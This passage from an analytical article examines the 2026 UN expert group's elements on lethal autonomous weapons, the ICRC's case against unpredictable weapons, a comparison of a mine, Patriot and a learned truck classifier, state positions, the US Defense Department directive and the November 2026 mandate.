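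The December version also recommends limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and number of attacks, as well as a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* covers an earlier agreement that already included limits on targets, duration and scope, and in den Bosch told delegates that part of the September draft followed that agreement's language.

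The December version requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not specify how much is enough. An officer who approves each strike has more control than one who only sets a search area, and the phrase could cover either, depending on the context. The adopted text still requires control and human judgement, which Robert in den Bosch counted among the group's main results.

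Only two of the December clauses relate specifically to learned systems. One recommends that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, "including through real-time machine learning". Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last day, so some form of this clause seems to have stayed in the text. The clause would not affect a network with fixed weights, even an opaque one. The other clause calls on states to reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets. A separate clause on automation bias applies equally to operators of rule-based software.

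### The ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Its argument rests on a rule in Additional Protocol I, under which an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

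The user of an autonomous weapon can direct it only in advance, by choosing a target profile, a place and a time. If the software is so opaque that nobody can tell what will trigger the weapon, choosing a profile does not direct the attack at anything in particular. The user also cannot limit the harm, because nobody knows which objects to keep out of the area. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere.

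The prohibition in the December version depends on whether people can anticipate the effects, which supports the reply that the law requires foreseeable effects, not an explained process. A rifleman can know where a bullet will go without understanding the chemistry of gunpowder. But he knows this from long experience under conditions that change little, and the user of a learned classifier also needs some basis for foreseeing its effects. That basis may be a test in farmland, which is little help in predicting how the classifier will perform on rocky ground.

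Statistical evidence could provide the missing basis. An artillery officer cannot predict exactly where one shell will land or explain why it fell 40 metres to the left, but she knows how widely such shells scatter. The law has never treated artillery as indiscriminate by nature just because individual shells are unpredictable. A classifier with a known error rate might deserve the same treatment.

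How much evidence that takes depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a commander will use a munition only if at least 95% of its strikes hit lawful targets, a threshold the law does not set, and the classifier detects 95% of lawful targets. If half the objects in the area are lawful targets, the formula from the mine example allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. A test on about 60 independent and representative images of other objects, with no false alarms, would establish with 95% confidence that the rate is within that limit. If only one object in a hundred is a lawful target, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.05%, and the test would need about 6,000 such images with no false alarms.

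Such evidence can be obtained for a weapon that attacks large warships in a known stretch of sea. It is much harder to obtain for a weapon used in a town where the enemy changes its camouflage every week, because the images stop being representative. Artillery scatter tables do not have this problem, since the enemy cannot change how a shell flies.

The words "by nature" are therefore the weakest part of the ICRC's argument. The same opaque network could be predictable enough for one use and indiscriminate in another, and the law already prohibits the indiscriminate use without banning the weapon. The argument is stronger against a weapon whose errors nobody can bound under any realistic conditions of use, which might include a system that keeps learning during an attack.

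The ICRC's formula also combines three conditions, and a weapon can meet some without meeting the others. If all three are necessary, a weapon that users can predict from tests but cannot explain would fail, even if it seldom hit the wrong target. The lack of an explanation is a serious problem for investigators, but it does not show that the user failed to direct the attack.

In a working paper published just before the September session, and before the last round of deletions, the ICRC (2026) called the draft elements a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would allow attacks on tanks but not on a civilian lorry carrying ammunition.

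### A mine, Patriot and a learned selector

The December version has more detailed requirements, and applying them to three weapons shows which features make them hard to meet. The weapon with a learned selector is a munition that searches for military trucks for up to half an hour.

| Requirement | Buried anti-vehicle mine without a timer | Patriot in automatic mode | Munition with a learned truck classifier |
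|---|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects | Only while someone controls the traffic | Yes, if they know about friendly flights and the criteria suit the enemy's missiles | Yes, if tests match the terrain and the mix of traffic |
| Limits on time and area | Fixed place, no end date | The crew can switch it off, but it covers a large volume of air | Half an hour, in a set search area |
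| Timely deactivation | No | Yes, if the crew notices the error | Needs a radio link or a self-destruct mechanism |
| People understand its capabilities and limitations | Easily | Only with training on its known errors | Through tests, since nobody can read the rule |
| Review after significant changes | Seldom arises | After major software changes | Possibly after every retraining |
| Measures against bias in data sets | No training data | No training data | Yes |

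The mine is the easiest of the three to understand, but the requirements are hardest to meet with a mine. It would need a working timer and a fence, or an owner who stays to watch it, and testing by the manufacturer could not replace these. If mines count as autonomous weapons, the clauses on time and area affect them more than the clauses on understanding do.

The clauses on target types and training would have been the most useful for Patriot, because its targeting criteria were too broad for Iraq and its crews did not know how it could fail. The requirement of human judgement would have helped less in the Tornado case if, as the British account suggests, a person authorised the launch. A state could nominally meet that requirement by having an officer press the button.

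The truck munition easily meets the limits on time and area. Its user mainly has to show that the error rate holds in that place after the latest retraining. The December clause on modifications helps because it covers any change that significantly affects target selection, whether an engineer edits a threshold or training alters a million weights. An army that retrains every few weeks would have to repeat the review each time, or run tests to show that the effect was insignificant. Many armies would find this hard to do during a war, and the December version makes it a recommendation ("should").

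These results support basing most rules on autonomy, since the same questions about time, place and foreseeable effects arise for all three weapons. Rules specific to machine learning would still be useful in some cases. For example, requiring local tests would matter far more for the truck classifier than for a simple pressure plate.

### What states want

Support for binding rules grew quickly. Varella reports that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

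Austria is among the states most insistent on a protocol. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. He wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements, and warned that otherwise each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland had told the group that the September draft was already the minimum it could accept, and favoured prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

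Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that each state should decide what form human control takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but gave no figures. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and Reuters reports that it sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

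One reasonable argument for national guidelines is that a state can revise its own rules faster than 128 states can amend a treaty. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a state follows its guidelines, and a state that does not trust its rivals has a reason to loosen its rules too. A treaty might not solve this either, because verifying that a network's tests match its conditions of use would require data that armies keep secret.

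On the day of the adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that they should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and did not want its agreement to imply that every "must" in the text reflects settled customary law. It also said that "control" does not mean constant direct human control, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This last point matters for understandability because outside investigators would often need both the code and the data to establish why a learned system attacked something.

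China and the United Kingdom took less definite positions. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules for emerging technologies within the convention, and wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept. The British delegate also wanted a mandate with broad support and did not call for a binding protocol. France told the group that the elements could later form an instrument but were not a treaty.

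### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had its own rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current debate still relies on the January 2023 version, which *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like "context-appropriate" in the UN draft, "appropriate" does not specify how much human judgment is required.

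The directive defines autonomous weapons by function, as the UN text does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator selected. The UN's exemption for a "specific group of targets" closely resembles this definition. A missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous under the directive, even if it uses a neural network to follow the tank.

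The American rules are in some respects broader than the UN elements. The US directive's scope, reproduced in Scharre's (2023) annotation for the Center for a New American Security, includes design, development, acquisition, testing and use. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons and non-lethal force. The UN text no longer mentions design and development. Human Rights Watch names the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which state asked for that deletion.

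The directive also requires new tests if a system's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive does not apply to mines, which are the hardest weapons to limit in time. It binds only the Department of Defense, which can change it without the agreement of other countries.

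### The November mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

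Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the outcome as two more years of work. In that time the expert group is to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status. A separate Anews report quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

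The difference between "develop" and "negotiate" is only partly symbolic. Delegates will bargain over wording either way, but states that accept a mandate to negotiate a protocol have agreed on the kind of document they are writing. Under the new mandate, the group could spend two years on detailed prohibitions and then recommend a voluntary declaration, so a government that opposes binding rules can take part without conceding anything about the result.

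The ICRC regretted the outcome and renewed its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations a month earlier. That committee decides by vote, whereas the conference in Geneva needed the consent of every participating state, including the United States and Russia.
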